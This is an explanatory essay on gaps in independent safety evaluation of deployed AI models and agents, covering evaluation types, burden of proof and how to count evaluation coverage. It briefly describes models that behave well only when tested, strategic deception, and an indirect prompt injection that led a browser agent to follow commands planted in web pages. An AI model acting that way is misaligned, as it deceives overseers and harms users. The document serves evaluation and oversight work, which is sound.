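# Missing independent safety evaluations of deployed AI models, and who should have to prove safety

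## What a safety evaluation is and who carries it out

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model or product can cause harm, whether it tends to cause harm, or whether its safeguards work. Developers test their own systems, and government institutes, non-profit groups, other companies and university researchers also run evaluations. Many widely used AI products have no published safety evaluation from anyone but the developer, and some have none at all.

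Manus, for example, is an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out whole tasks, such as screening job applications or researching property, with little human direction. A company considering it for office work could easily find performance figures. eWeek's *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI's?* gives the scores that the developers announced on GAIA, a set of test problems for AI assistants. On the easiest level, Manus scored 86.5%, against 74.3% for OpenAI.

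Safety information is much harder to find. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public sources on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025, then gave the developers four weeks to send corrections. Their form had eight fields on safety and evaluation, including guardrails, the developer's own test results and outside testing, and they could fill in only one for Manus. They also listed Manus among eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. They found documented outside testing for only three of the 30 agents (Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex).

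None of this shows that Manus is unsafe. But while the buyer knows how well the agent solves test problems, it has no independent account of what might go wrong once the agent can act on the company's behalf. This raises the questions of how large such gaps are across the AI products people use, who should have to fill them, and whether a company or public body that finds one should change what it buys. The answers depend partly on what counts as an evaluation, and people use the word for quite different tests.

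### What the tests look for

Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could help someone do without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how this government body tests frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Its staff concentrate on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, where the harm could be largest. Their cheapest method is a bank of questions. A language model marks the answers against a rubric written by specialists, and the staff calibrate its marking against scores from human experts. To test hacking, they give the model software tools and see whether it can find a "flag" hidden in a target computer. The slowest method is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the AI system and with existing tools such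 as internet search.

A round of automated tests takes a few days, while one that relies heavily on experts can take several weeks. The institute warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that the testers did not find the prompts and tools needed to bring it out.

A second group of evaluations tests for harmful tendencies, meaning what a model does when it could do otherwise. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety eval" for these tests and excludes tests of specific capabilities. Its examples include a user who asks for ways to hurt themselves, and one who asks for the right dose of a drug with no harmful intent, where a bad answer could still do serious damage. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for stranger behaviour, has tested models for strategic deception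 and for "evaluation awareness", signs that a model can tell a test from real use. Evaluation awareness matters because a model that behaved well only when tested would pass.

Evaluations also test a model's safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring. The testers act as attackers. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as testing whether an adversary can "break through" the restrictions. A prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak.

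A good result on one of these is little evidence about the others. A model that can't provide useful information about pathogens needs no filter on the subject, while a model that can provide a great deal may be acceptable only as long as its filter works. Because Anthropic uses the term narrowly, two organisations can also both report "safety evaluations" and have tested entirely different things. The broad sense, which covers capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, is more useful to a buyer, provided the buyer asks which of them the tester examined.

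### The model and the product

Whether the tester examined a model or a product matters just as much. A model is the trained system itself, such as one version of GPT or Claude. A product combines a model with instructions, memory, tools such as a web browser, and rules about when to stop and ask the user. The company that develops a model and makes it available is its provider. An organisation that uses the model in its own product or work is a deployer.

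Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build their own agents, and different companies control different parts of the resulting system. According to Staufer and colleagues, Breeze runs on OpenAI's models. HubSpot adds a protective layer, and each customer decides what its agent does and whether it needs approval before acting. OpenAI can test its model thoroughly without seeing any of those choices. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and customers have no way to inspect the model.

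Some dangers appear only when a model is built into a product. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an agent that reads web pages and acts on them. In 2025 security researchers showed that the agent could follow commands planted in a page's text, which is called indirect prompt injection, and that a different attack could extract data from services the user had connected. Someone who tested the underlying model in a chat window might well notice that it was easy to trick, but would learn little about what an attacker could reach through the browser.

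Model tests are still useful because nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A weakness in one of these may affect many products, and evaluators can learn a lot by studying a handful of models. But it is hard to know which test applies to which purchase. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared system for reporting AI flaws, notes that "Claude" covers several model families and versions, different reasoning modes, and access through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. An evaluation "of Claude" that omits these details may not cover what the buyer will use.

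### Before release, after release, and the system card

Testing before release is valuable because the developer can still fix problems or hold the model back. But outside testers usually have to work on an unfinished version and to a tight timetable. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's scorecard of AI companies, reports that the UK institute worked from an "early snapshot" of one model and Apollo Research from a "pre-deployment snapshot". If the developer continues training after handing over the snapshot, the public gets a somewhat different model from the one the outsiders tested.

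Anyone with access to a model can test it after release, and there is good reason to keep testing, because each evaluation describes a particular version at a particular date. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a model should be tested again after a significant update, the addition of a tool such as web search, or extra training for a particular field. Even an unchanged model can become more capable, because outsiders develop better software to run it in or find new ways around its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues add that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings nobody considered during development.

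Even a current evaluation does not certify that a system is safe. In setting out its early lessons, the UK institute judged the science too young for outside evaluators to give that assurance with confidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of the state's governor, worried that people would read pre-release tests as such an assurance. They wanted developers to disclose how much time and access the outside testers had, who paid them and what they were free to publish.

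Most readers find the results in a system card, also called a model card, which a provider publishes with a release to report its tests and safeguards. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes these documents as covering topics from a system's autonomy and behaviour to real-world risk analyses. For ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate websites for the user, OpenAI reported on jailbreaks, false statements, fairness, hacking ability, autonomy, compliance with its usage policies, and risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

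A system card is the provider's own account, even where it describes other people's work. In its indicator, the Future of Life Institute reports that one company wrote its own summary of the evaluators' main findings. The evaluators could publish separately, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text. A reader who sees an outside tester named in a system card should also look for the tester's own report.

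### First, second and third parties

In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own system, as OpenAI did for the ChatGPT Agent card. The developer knows the system best and can examine parts that nobody else can, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result.

A second-party evaluation is carried out by a contractor that the developer hires. HubSpot's Breeze is a likely example. Staufer and colleagues report that PacketLabs carried out a penetration test on it, an authorised attempt to break in, and companies normally commission and pay for such tests. HubSpot disclosed neither the method nor the results. Because a penetration test covers only security, even a full report would have left most questions about harmful behaviour unanswered.

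In a third-party evaluation, someone who does not answer to the developer tests the model. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, tested 24 prominent language models with the same five sets of safety tests, which covered violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Using the same tests for every model lets readers compare them, which is hard when each developer picks its own tests.

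Bommasani and colleagues see three strengths in third-party evaluation. Far more people are willing to do it than any developer could employ, they notice different things because they come from more varied places and disciplines, and they have no commercial tie to the developer. The advantage in numbers applies mainly after release, since a developer will show an unreleased model to only a few evaluators. The independence of those few depends on the terms they accept.

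Four kinds of body do most of this work:

- Government institutes include the UK's and its counterparts in France and Singapore. They can draw on national security expertise that private testers lack, and they cooperate. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* belongs to a series of guides from an international network of such bodies, and members from countries including Japan, Kenya and South Korea have taken part in joint exercises on testing agents.
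- Among the non-profits, METR tests what models can do on their own, and SecureBio tests for biological risks.
- Firms include Pattern Labs, which tests cyber capabilities, and sometimes a competitor. Brave, which makes a rival browser, found one of the prompt injection weaknesses in Comet, as the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry records.
- Academic groups, like the one at Stanford, mostly test models that are already public, and tend to publish their methods in full.

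An evaluator's type of organization does not determine whether it is a second or third party. A non-profit paid by the developer is a second party, while a competitor's security team can be a third party. Many arrangements fall between the two. The developer may not pay the evaluator but still have a right to review the findings, or outsiders may get less access than they expected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

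### The parts of a burden of proof

The company that wants to use Manus has found no outside test of it. Whether that is the seller's problem, the buyer's or a regulator's is a question about the burden of proof. This legal idea has four parts, which people in AI policy often don't distinguish when they borrow it.

A rule about who must prove safety determines who has to produce evidence and who has to persuade the decision-maker. The party that has to persuade loses if the decision-maker remains unconvinced after hearing everything. The rule also sets a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence has to be. Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt. Finally, the rule sets a default, which is the outcome that holds while the question stays open.

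A provider can have a duty to produce evidence of safety without a duty to persuade anyone, or a duty to persuade without a duty to produce the evidence. A law might require every provider to publish a system card but let the product stay on sale whatever the card contained. A regulator could instead require the provider to make the case for safety but have a government institute run the tests.

How hard it is to prove safety also depends on the standard. A provider might be able to support the claim "Our automated tests found nothing alarming" within a week. Supporting the claim "The risk of serious harm is below this limit" takes far more, and may require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Two people who agree that providers should have to prove safety may be asking for completely different things if one has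 the first claim in mind and the other the second.

The default often decides the matter, because evidence about AI systems is so frequently missing. Where no rule requires proof of safety before release, the product goes on sale, and anyone who suspects a danger has to demonstrate it, perhaps without the access needed to do so. For prescription medicines in the United States, by contrast, the manufacturer has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Buyers also set defaults. If the company's purchasing rules allow any software without a known serious fault, it can approve Manus without an outside test, but if the rules require such a test, it can't approve Manus until somebody supplies one.

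## Counting which deployed models have been evaluated

A purchasing rule that asks for an outside test works only if the buyer can find out whether such a test exists. A buyer can search for a test of one product, but a regulator who wants to know how often such tests are missing needs a count. Two careful people can count the same ten models and report 18% and 83% without either making a mistake, because each has to choose which models to include, what to treat as a single model, which risks to ask about, what to accept as published, where to look, how to record the findings and when to stop.

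Both are measuring coverage, the share of a defined set of deployed models that has a published evaluation of a stated kind. For n models:

coverage = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here e is 1 if a model has a qualifying evaluation and 0 if it has none, which is an evaluation gap, and w is the weight the person counting gives that model. The weights add up to 1. If they are equal, the sum is the share of models with an evaluation. If each weight is the model's share of use, the sum is the share of use that goes to models with an evaluation.

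An invented market shows how much depends on the choices. It has ten models:

| Model | Share of use | Any published evaluation | Evaluation of the exact version deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 25% | Yes | No |
| C | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| D | 8% | No | No |
| E | 5% | No | No |
| F | 3% | Yes | No |
| G | 2% | No | No |
| H | 1% | No | No |
| I | 0.5% | No | No |
| J | 0.5% | No | No |

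Four of the ten models have been evaluated, so coverage by count is 40%. Those four account for 40 + 25 + 15 + 3 = 83% of use. The first figure is more useful to a buyer considering a little-known model, and the second to someone who wants to know what most people are exposed to.

### Choosing the models

Counting every release pushes coverage by count towards zero. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to powerful models, public repositories host millions of models, and a substantial share are modified copies of a much smaller number of originals. Adding 90 obscure, unevaluated copies to the invented market would reduce coverage by count from 40% to 4%, while coverage by use would stay close to 83%.

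It is unsafe to assume that an evaluation of the original model also holds for its copies. The same proposal cites research in which a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing were enough to remove a model's safety training. Whoever does the count can reasonably leave the copies out, as long as they disclose the omission.

Counting only the most-used products has the opposite effect. In the invented market, coverage is complete for the top three models, and for the top five it is 60% by count and 86% by use. A count restricted to frontier models will probably also show high coverage, because bodies such as the UK institute concentrate on them, but it excludes the cheaper models that many businesses use.

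Counting evaluated models also requires a list of deployed models. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) combined several public lists, including a popular leaderboard and a report on AI safety work in China by the consultancy Concordia AI. They then added providers found in technical reports and included every official release, even versions that the original developer had adapted. A list drawn from one English-language leaderboard would have been quicker to make but would have missed models that few English speakers use.

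The rule for choosing which companies to study can also determine the result. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) covers nine companies that offer their own models to developers, all chosen partly because they had published at least one safety document. That rule suited the study's purpose, which was to find out whether outsiders can connect such documents to the models in service, but it means the sample can't be used to estimate how many providers publish nothing.

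### Deciding what counts as one model

Someone counting evaluated models can count model families, exact versions or products. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish a family identifier such as "GPT-5", which names a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which names one fixed version. A family name can stay the same while the provider replaces the model behind it. For example, software developers have been able to request "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and DeepSeek has used the name for several versions since then.

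OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record many changes of this kind. In June 2025 the company withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. Anyone who tested "o4-mini" during those days may have evaluated the withdrawn snapshot.

In the invented market, testers examined the exact deployed version of only two models, A and C. If only those two count as evaluated, coverage falls to 20% by count and 55% by use. Most of the drop in coverage by use comes from B, which has a quarter of the market.

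It is hard for outsiders to confirm that a deployed model is exactly the version that was evaluated. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each general model name currently pointed to. None published enough for an outsider to check that the model answering a request was the one described in the safety documents. Providers can also change a filter, the hidden instructions or the routing between models without changing the model itself. A count that required outside verification would have to record zero evaluated models for all nine providers. In practice, anyone doing the count has to rely on the provider's statement about which version is deployed, and should disclose this.

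Providers don't always make clear which version of a model they tested. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, many of the results in its system card came from an earlier checkpoint, a saved stage of training. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that he worked this out only after finishing a first draft about the results. An OpenAI employee had explained online that the company ran its tests for severe risks on the earlier checkpoint, and that the released model was better. The released model may have been more useful, but the more capable a model is, the less reassuring older danger tests are. Providers can easily prevent this confusion, as OpenAI did in its *o3-mini System Card* from January 2025, which listed both checkpoints and stated which tests the company had run on the earlier one.

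### The GPT-5.4 Pro case

In March 2026 a dispute broke out over GPT-5.4 Pro, whose name appeared on no system card. OpenAI released it on 5 March together with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning and computer use* described Pro as a "beefed-up version" for particularly complex tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published the same day, covered only the Thinking model.

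In an online post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected that they could find no safety evaluation of Pro, which they argued was probably the best model in the world at many tasks that matter for catastrophic risk, including biological research and hacking ("SOTA" means state of the art). They based this ranking on OpenAI's published performance figures. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, Pro scored 83.3%, against 77.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also led on a test of web research, but came second to Gemini on one set of expert-level questions when the models had no tools.

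The two had found the gap by accident. While running a biology benchmark, they spent $6,000 on computing for GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to test GPT-5.2 Thinking. The scores were noticeably higher than they expected, so they looked for OpenAI's own safety results for the Pro version and found none.

They thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI already ran filters for dangerous requests. They also accepted that the company might have tested Pro privately, although they thought it probably had not run the full set of tests.

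Readers soon pointed out that the practice went back at least to o3-pro in June 2025 and that others had already complained about it. They also thought Pro was probably not a separate model. It appears to be the Thinking model run with more computation, producing several lines of reasoning in parallel and selecting the best. The authors corrected the post and suggested that "system" would be more accurate than "model". They kept their recommendations because OpenAI charged far more for Pro, listed it separately for developers and presented it as stronger.

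OpenAI had explained its approach when it launched o3-pro, referring readers to the o3 system card and saying that both products used the same underlying model. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI called the results for GPT-5 Thinking "strong proxies" for the Pro setting and did not rerun most of the tests. A commenter on the GPT-5.4 post inferred OpenAI's reasoning: if it has shown that a model is safe whatever software an outsider wraps around it, then its own wrapper should add no new danger.

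That argument depends on very thorough tests of the underlying model. But in both the GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 cards, OpenAI described its capability results as a lower bound, because longer runs or different software might reveal greater capability. A lower bound for Thinking cannot show that Pro stays below a danger threshold. OpenAI made an exception in 2025 and tested Pro on biology, because GPT-5 Thinking was close to the company's "High" threshold for biological risk and parallel computation could raise some scores.

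That result mattered less by GPT-5.4, because OpenAI was already treating the Thinking model as High for both biology and cybersecurity and had applied the matching safeguards. A higher score from Pro would have mattered mainly if it reached the next level. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI had judged that Thinking had no plausible chance of reaching High, and the public had only the proxy to rely on.

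Miles Brundage, who had earlier led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the o3-pro decision. He argued that a "system card" has that name because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He added that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment wasn't worth the effort, it should have said so. Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's own results on the charts.

Brundage's rule is the right one for a buyer, who will use the product and not the model alone. It doesn't require OpenAI to repeat every test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) states that Pro is the same model with parallel computation, that OpenAI generally used GPT-5.5's results as a proxy for Pro's, and that it tested Pro separately where the setting could materially change the risk. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, thought this was fine in most cases.

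Anyone counting evaluated models should therefore record "tested by proxy" as a separate category and give the total with and without it. GPT-5.4 Pro was a gap in evaluation only if products are counted separately rather than by model family, and even then the gap was much smaller than the original post suggested.

From GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI lets developers switch Pro on as a setting instead of offering it as a separate model, and according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, the GPT-6 models work the same way. A count of model names would therefore include one fewer untested entry, even if nobody had run a new test.

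### Choosing the risks and the standard for a published test

Recording only whether each model has been evaluated doesn't show which dangers the testers looked for. Suppose someone counting evaluations in the invented market checks for published tests of five risks in each of the ten models. That makes 50 pairs of model and risk, and if published tests cover nine of them, coverage is 18%. The four models counted as evaluated account for 20 of the pairs, and 11 of those have no published test.

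This figure gives every pair the same weight, so a missing test for biological misuse of model A counts no more than a missing test for bias in model J. Whoever does the count could weight the risks by seriousness, but people will disagree about the weights. Publishing the full grid lets readers apply their own.

The choice of which risks to count can also reverse the ranking of providers. Reuel and colleagues counted reports on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, privacy, environmental impact, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They reviewed joint evaluations with the UK institute, METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them because they dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. A provider with excellent biosecurity tests and nothing on bias would do badly in their count and well in one that covered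 only catastrophic risks.

Whoever is counting then has to decide what qualifies as a published evaluation. Reuel and colleagues accepted technical papers, system cards, blog posts and press releases from developers, and leaderboards and peer-reviewed papers from outsiders. Peer review removes some weak work, but it is slow compared with how quickly models are replaced. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro less than three months later, so an outside study of the first could easily still have been under review when the second replaced it. Requiring peer review for outside studies will therefore tend to make the newest models look the least examined.

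Vague mentions of testing are a harder problem than unreviewed papers. Someone who counts HubSpot's bare mention of a security test on Breeze raises the total but learns nothing about the product. A sensible minimum is to count only documents that identify the tester, the version, the risk, the method and the result.

Abraham and Bucknall set a stricter standard for linking a safety document to a model. The document had to identify the exact version, developers had to still have access to that version, and the method had to be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test. They labelled the failures "version unspecified", "version inaccessible" or "methodology underspecified". These labels are more useful than a zero alone, because each kind of failure needs a different remedy. An inaccessible version is a weaker objection than the other two, because an evaluation of a retired model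 may have been good even if nobody can now repeat it.

### Searching, recording and stopping

More searching can only raise coverage, since it changes zeros to ones. Reuel and colleagues searched from July to October 2025. They went through providers' websites by hand, ran structured queries in the research tool Paperfinder, checked leaderboards and followed up reports that other documents mentioned.

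Researchers can estimate how many evaluations a search missed by checking how many it found from a set already known from other sources. If it found four out of five of these, an observed coverage of 40% suggests true coverage of about 50%.

The search for evaluations should start with the most-used models. Overlooking the only evaluation of A would lower coverage by use by 40 percentage points, while overlooking one of J would lower it by half a point. Abraham and Bucknall have a good way to check zeros. Whenever no provider met one of their criteria, they searched archived pages, software references and the appendices of system cards for a counterexample, and kept a separate record of near misses.

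For each score, they also stored a row of evidence with the source, the date they opened it and the exact passage, for a total of more than 270 rows. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score and whether similar cases were treated alike. This is a good way to catch unsupported scores, but the co-author did not score the providers independently, so readers can't tell how often two people would have disagreed. If a count will influence a law or a large contract, two people should independently score the same sample and report how often they agree.

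The record also has to separate developers' tests from outsiders' tests, and one document may contain both. Of the 248 sources published after release that Reuel and colleagues collected, 211 were wholly third-party and 17 wholly first-party. In the other 20, a provider reported on its own model and on its competitors' models. The researchers classified the results on the provider's own model as first-party and the rest as third-party. A single label for each document would have either discarded outside evidence about the competitors or treated a company's test of itself as independent.

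Finally, the count needs a cut-off date, because providers revise system cards after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September. On 22 September OpenAI corrected some health scores, which a misconfigured test had distorted, and added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added another on "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. The card therefore had entries for Sol, Luna and dots by 30 September, but had nothing about them on 21 September. The same date should apply to the list of deployed models, or the person counting may search for evaluations of models that the provider has already withdrawn.

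### When the search finds nothing

The most common error is to assume that an evaluation wasn't done because none was found. A count of published evaluations can support only a limited statement, such as "We found no published third-party test of this version for biological misuse in these sources up to 1 November", not "Nobody has tested this model." Blank fields in the AI Agent Index have this limited meaning. Similarly, an empty cell in *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a public database of test results, means only that nobody has made a claim.

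Confidential tests are one reason to treat these counts with caution. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI consulted the British and American government institutes about o1, but the system card did not include their evaluations. Someone counting from the card would know that the institutes had been involved, but not what they had tested or found. The entry should still be zero, because a buyer can't use an unpublished result, but a note should record that unpublished tests may exist.

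A search can also miss evaluations because of language. Reuel and colleagues used a Chinese source to choose models, but an English query such as "evaluating foundation models on" bias may not find a study published only in Chinese. Searchers who read only English should either recruit someone who reads the provider's main language or mark the entry "not searched", because a zero could make the provider look less tested than it is.

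These two errors make coverage look too low. Accepting vague mentions, or counting a test of an old version as a test of the new one, makes it look too high. Because the errors can run in both directions, a published coverage figure isn't a safe minimum.

Another weakness of coverage by use is that the usage shares are often unknown. Providers may release no figures, or one may report weekly users while another reports the volume of text processed. Knowing only the models' order of popularity doesn't narrow the estimate much. In the invented market, with evaluations of the first, second, third and sixth models, coverage by use could be anywhere from 40%, if all ten had equal shares, to almost 100%, if the top three had nearly all the users. Without reliable usage data, it is better to report the count by model with this range beside it than to publish a single percentage based on guessed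 weights.

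## What the published counts have found

Published counts of AI safety evaluations range in size from a close study of 30 agents to a database of 5,816 models. None starts from a list of every system in use, so none measures coverage across the whole market. They also measure different things, so anyone who quotes a headline figure without knowing what it measures will probably misread it. One records whether a company has published anything, another how much detail it gave, a third whether a second organisation has reported on the same test, and a fourth what a panel of experts thought of the evidence.

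### Tests of agents

Staufer and colleagues chose the agents for their index from 95 candidates. They kept those that could work through several steps towards a broad goal without constant supervision, change things outside the chat window and cope with vague instructions. Each agent also had to be open to the public, usable without programming and important by some measure, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Of the 30 that qualified, 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents, 12 are chat assistants and five work mainly through a browser.

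The researchers looked for public information on 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, covering subjects from price to emergency stops. They found none for 227. Of the 240 fields on safety and evaluation, eight per agent, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with 92 (8%) of the other 1,110. This difference makes it hard to argue that these companies simply publish little about anything.

Two of the eight fields directly concern evaluation gaps. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 the researchers found no information about outside testing. The other seven had an entry for outside testing, but the researchers considered the testing documented for only three and don't explain the other four. One of those four must be Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because it was the only agent with all eight safety fields filled. Its entry cites a test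 of resistance to attacks, in the system card for the underlying model, Opus 4.5. Another may be HubSpot's Breeze, which has only a brief mention of a penetration test. Coverage for outside testing is 10% if only the three count, and 23% if any entry counts.

These figures are low partly because the researchers recorded the safety features of the agent itself and did not normally count evaluations of the underlying model. A company can therefore build on a thoroughly tested model and still have a blank entry. Leaving out those evaluations makes sense, given how much of the danger comes from an agent's tools and permissions. But outsiders may still have tested the models inside some of the 23 products.

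Even system cards for agents are hard to count. The paper lists four agents with their own card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A later case study in the same paper describes ChatGPT Agent as one of only two. The counts may differ over what qualifies as a separate card, since the evidence for Claude Code is a section on misuse in the Opus 4.5 card. Developers published capability scores for nine agents and internal safety results for five.

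Enterprise platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. Makers of enterprise platforms mostly treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates, and often leave customers to set up guardrails. Some of these figures have changed. The University of Cambridge's press release of February 2026 gave 198 empty fields instead of 227, with 64% empty for browser agents and 63% for enterprise platforms. There are only five browser agents, so a single field changes their percentage by 2.5 points, and the ranking of these two groups means little.

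The entries look fairly reliable. A second researcher reviewed every one, and the team had to settle disagreements over only 37 of the 1,350. The team also invited companies to correct their entries, but only about 23% replied in some way, and it received substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. It incorporated these comments but had promised to keep the correspondence confidential, so readers can't see what the companies disputed. The companies that didn't reply may have agreed with their entries, or the email may not have reached anyone who cared.

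The index also favours well-known products. It leaves out agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis, and smaller developers may publish more or less than the ones it includes.

### Detail in the reports

Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail each report gave on their seven social-impact topics. A report scored 0 if it had nothing on the topic, 1 for a vague mention such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. On energy and money, a developer could earn a 1 just by giving technical details, such as the type of chip, from which a reader might estimate energy use or spending. The researchers scored 186 reports that developers published with a release, and the 248 later sources. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports 2.64.

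Outsiders score more than three times as high as developers on these topics, but the scores measure detail and can't be used to compare coverage, because only developers can score zero for omitting a topic. The researchers enter a 0 when a developer's release report has nothing on privacy, but they enter nothing when no outsider has tested a model for privacy, because there is no report to score. Consistent with this, the data on the working conditions of data labellers and moderators contains 186 first-party entries, one for each release report, and no third-party entries.

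Suppose there are ten models. Developers report on bias for four of them, scoring 2 each time, and publish nothing on bias for the other six. Their average is

(4 × 2 + 6 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.8

Outsiders test two of the ten models and describe both tests in full, so their average is 3.0. They appear nearly four times as good as the developers, even though the developers test four of the models.

The peer-review requirement for outside papers has the same effect, because reviewers usually insist on a description of the method. The average of 2.64 is good evidence that outsiders who publish tend to explain what they did, but it doesn't measure how many models they have never looked at.

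The same data does show coverage for developers, because the researchers counted how many release reports had nothing on each topic. The share was lowest for sensitive content, at half. It was 54% for financial cost, 59% for environmental impact, 65% for unequal performance between groups, 67% for bias, 83% for privacy and 92% for labour. Across all seven topics, 873 of the 1,302 pairs of report and topic (67%) were empty. The remaining third includes vague mentions, so the share with an actual result is smaller.

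The release reports alone also score lower than the headline average of 0.77. Weighting the paper's quarterly averages by the number of models released gives about 0.56. The headline average apparently includes what developers published later, which tends to be more complete. A buyer who reads only a new model's release report should expect the lower figure.

Release reports have become less detailed. The same weighting gives an average of 0.84 for models released in 2022, 0.58 for 2023, 0.55 for 2024 and 0.42 for the first three quarters of 2025. Reporting on environmental impact fell furthest, from 1.71 in 2022 to 0.23 in 2025. The decline also happened within companies, so the arrival of new companies that publish little could explain only part of it. Meta described its bias tests well for OPT and the first two Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Google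 and Anthropic show similar trends.

The latest figures are less clear. The average dropped to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rose to 0.66 in the third, with large gains on bias, sensitive content and privacy. The third-quarter average covers only 11 models, so a few thorough reports could account for the whole rise. It would take several more quarters to tell whether companies had changed their practices.

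The decline also can't show that developers now test less for help with weapons or hacking, because the study left those risks out. Developers may have moved their effort to them from the risks the study covered. The scoring was consistent. Two people independently scored 390 items, gave the same score 85% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. But they scored how fully a developer had described a test, so a badly designed test can still earn a 3 if it is described well enough.

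### Checks by a second organisation

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone with access to the model and the questions can rerun it, so benchmark results should be among the easiest evidence to check. *Evaluation Cards* collects results from leaderboards, testing software and direct submissions. On 4 June 2026 it held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

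Those numbers give about 3.7 million possible pairs of model and benchmark, and 49,865 of them, a little over 1%, had a result. Nobody would want to test every pair, since many benchmarks are out of date or irrelevant to a given model. But the percentages all describe only the pairs that somebody has tested.

In 98.2% of those pairs, only one party had reported a result, with no confirmation from anyone else. That party is often an outsider who runs a leaderboard rather than the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 95.5% of the 401 models had results from third parties only.

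Confirmation would be useful because organisations often report different scores for the same model and benchmark. The researchers found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark. The scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of these cases (51.9%). GPT-5's reported scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, a gap so wide that the two organisations may well have tested different versions of the model or used very different methods.

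The paper also gives a much lower disagreement rate, 7.2%, for all of the roughly 900 pairs that more than one party had reported. In most of those pairs, the parties apparently didn't report comparable measures. The 51.9% is therefore a better guide to how often two testers agree, although 181 cases is a small and probably unusual sample. The threshold is also crude because it doesn't account for chance. On a benchmark of 30 questions, two answers marked differently are enough to exceed it.

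Readers usually can't find out why two scores differ, because in 96.5% of cases the report lacked at least one setting that another tester would need. The settings most often missing were the maximum answer length and the "temperature", which controls how much the model's answers vary. For 180 pairs that both outsiders and developers had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

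Another weakness is the software that matches names. One source may call a model "gpt-4" and another "OpenAI GPT-4", and benchmark names vary too. When the researchers checked samples of 200, the software had identified 98.3% of the models correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. If it treats two names for one benchmark as separate tests, it will miss that two parties have reported the same thing, and the 98.2% will be too high. Merging two different benchmarks would create disagreements that don't exist.

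### Outside testing at nine large companies

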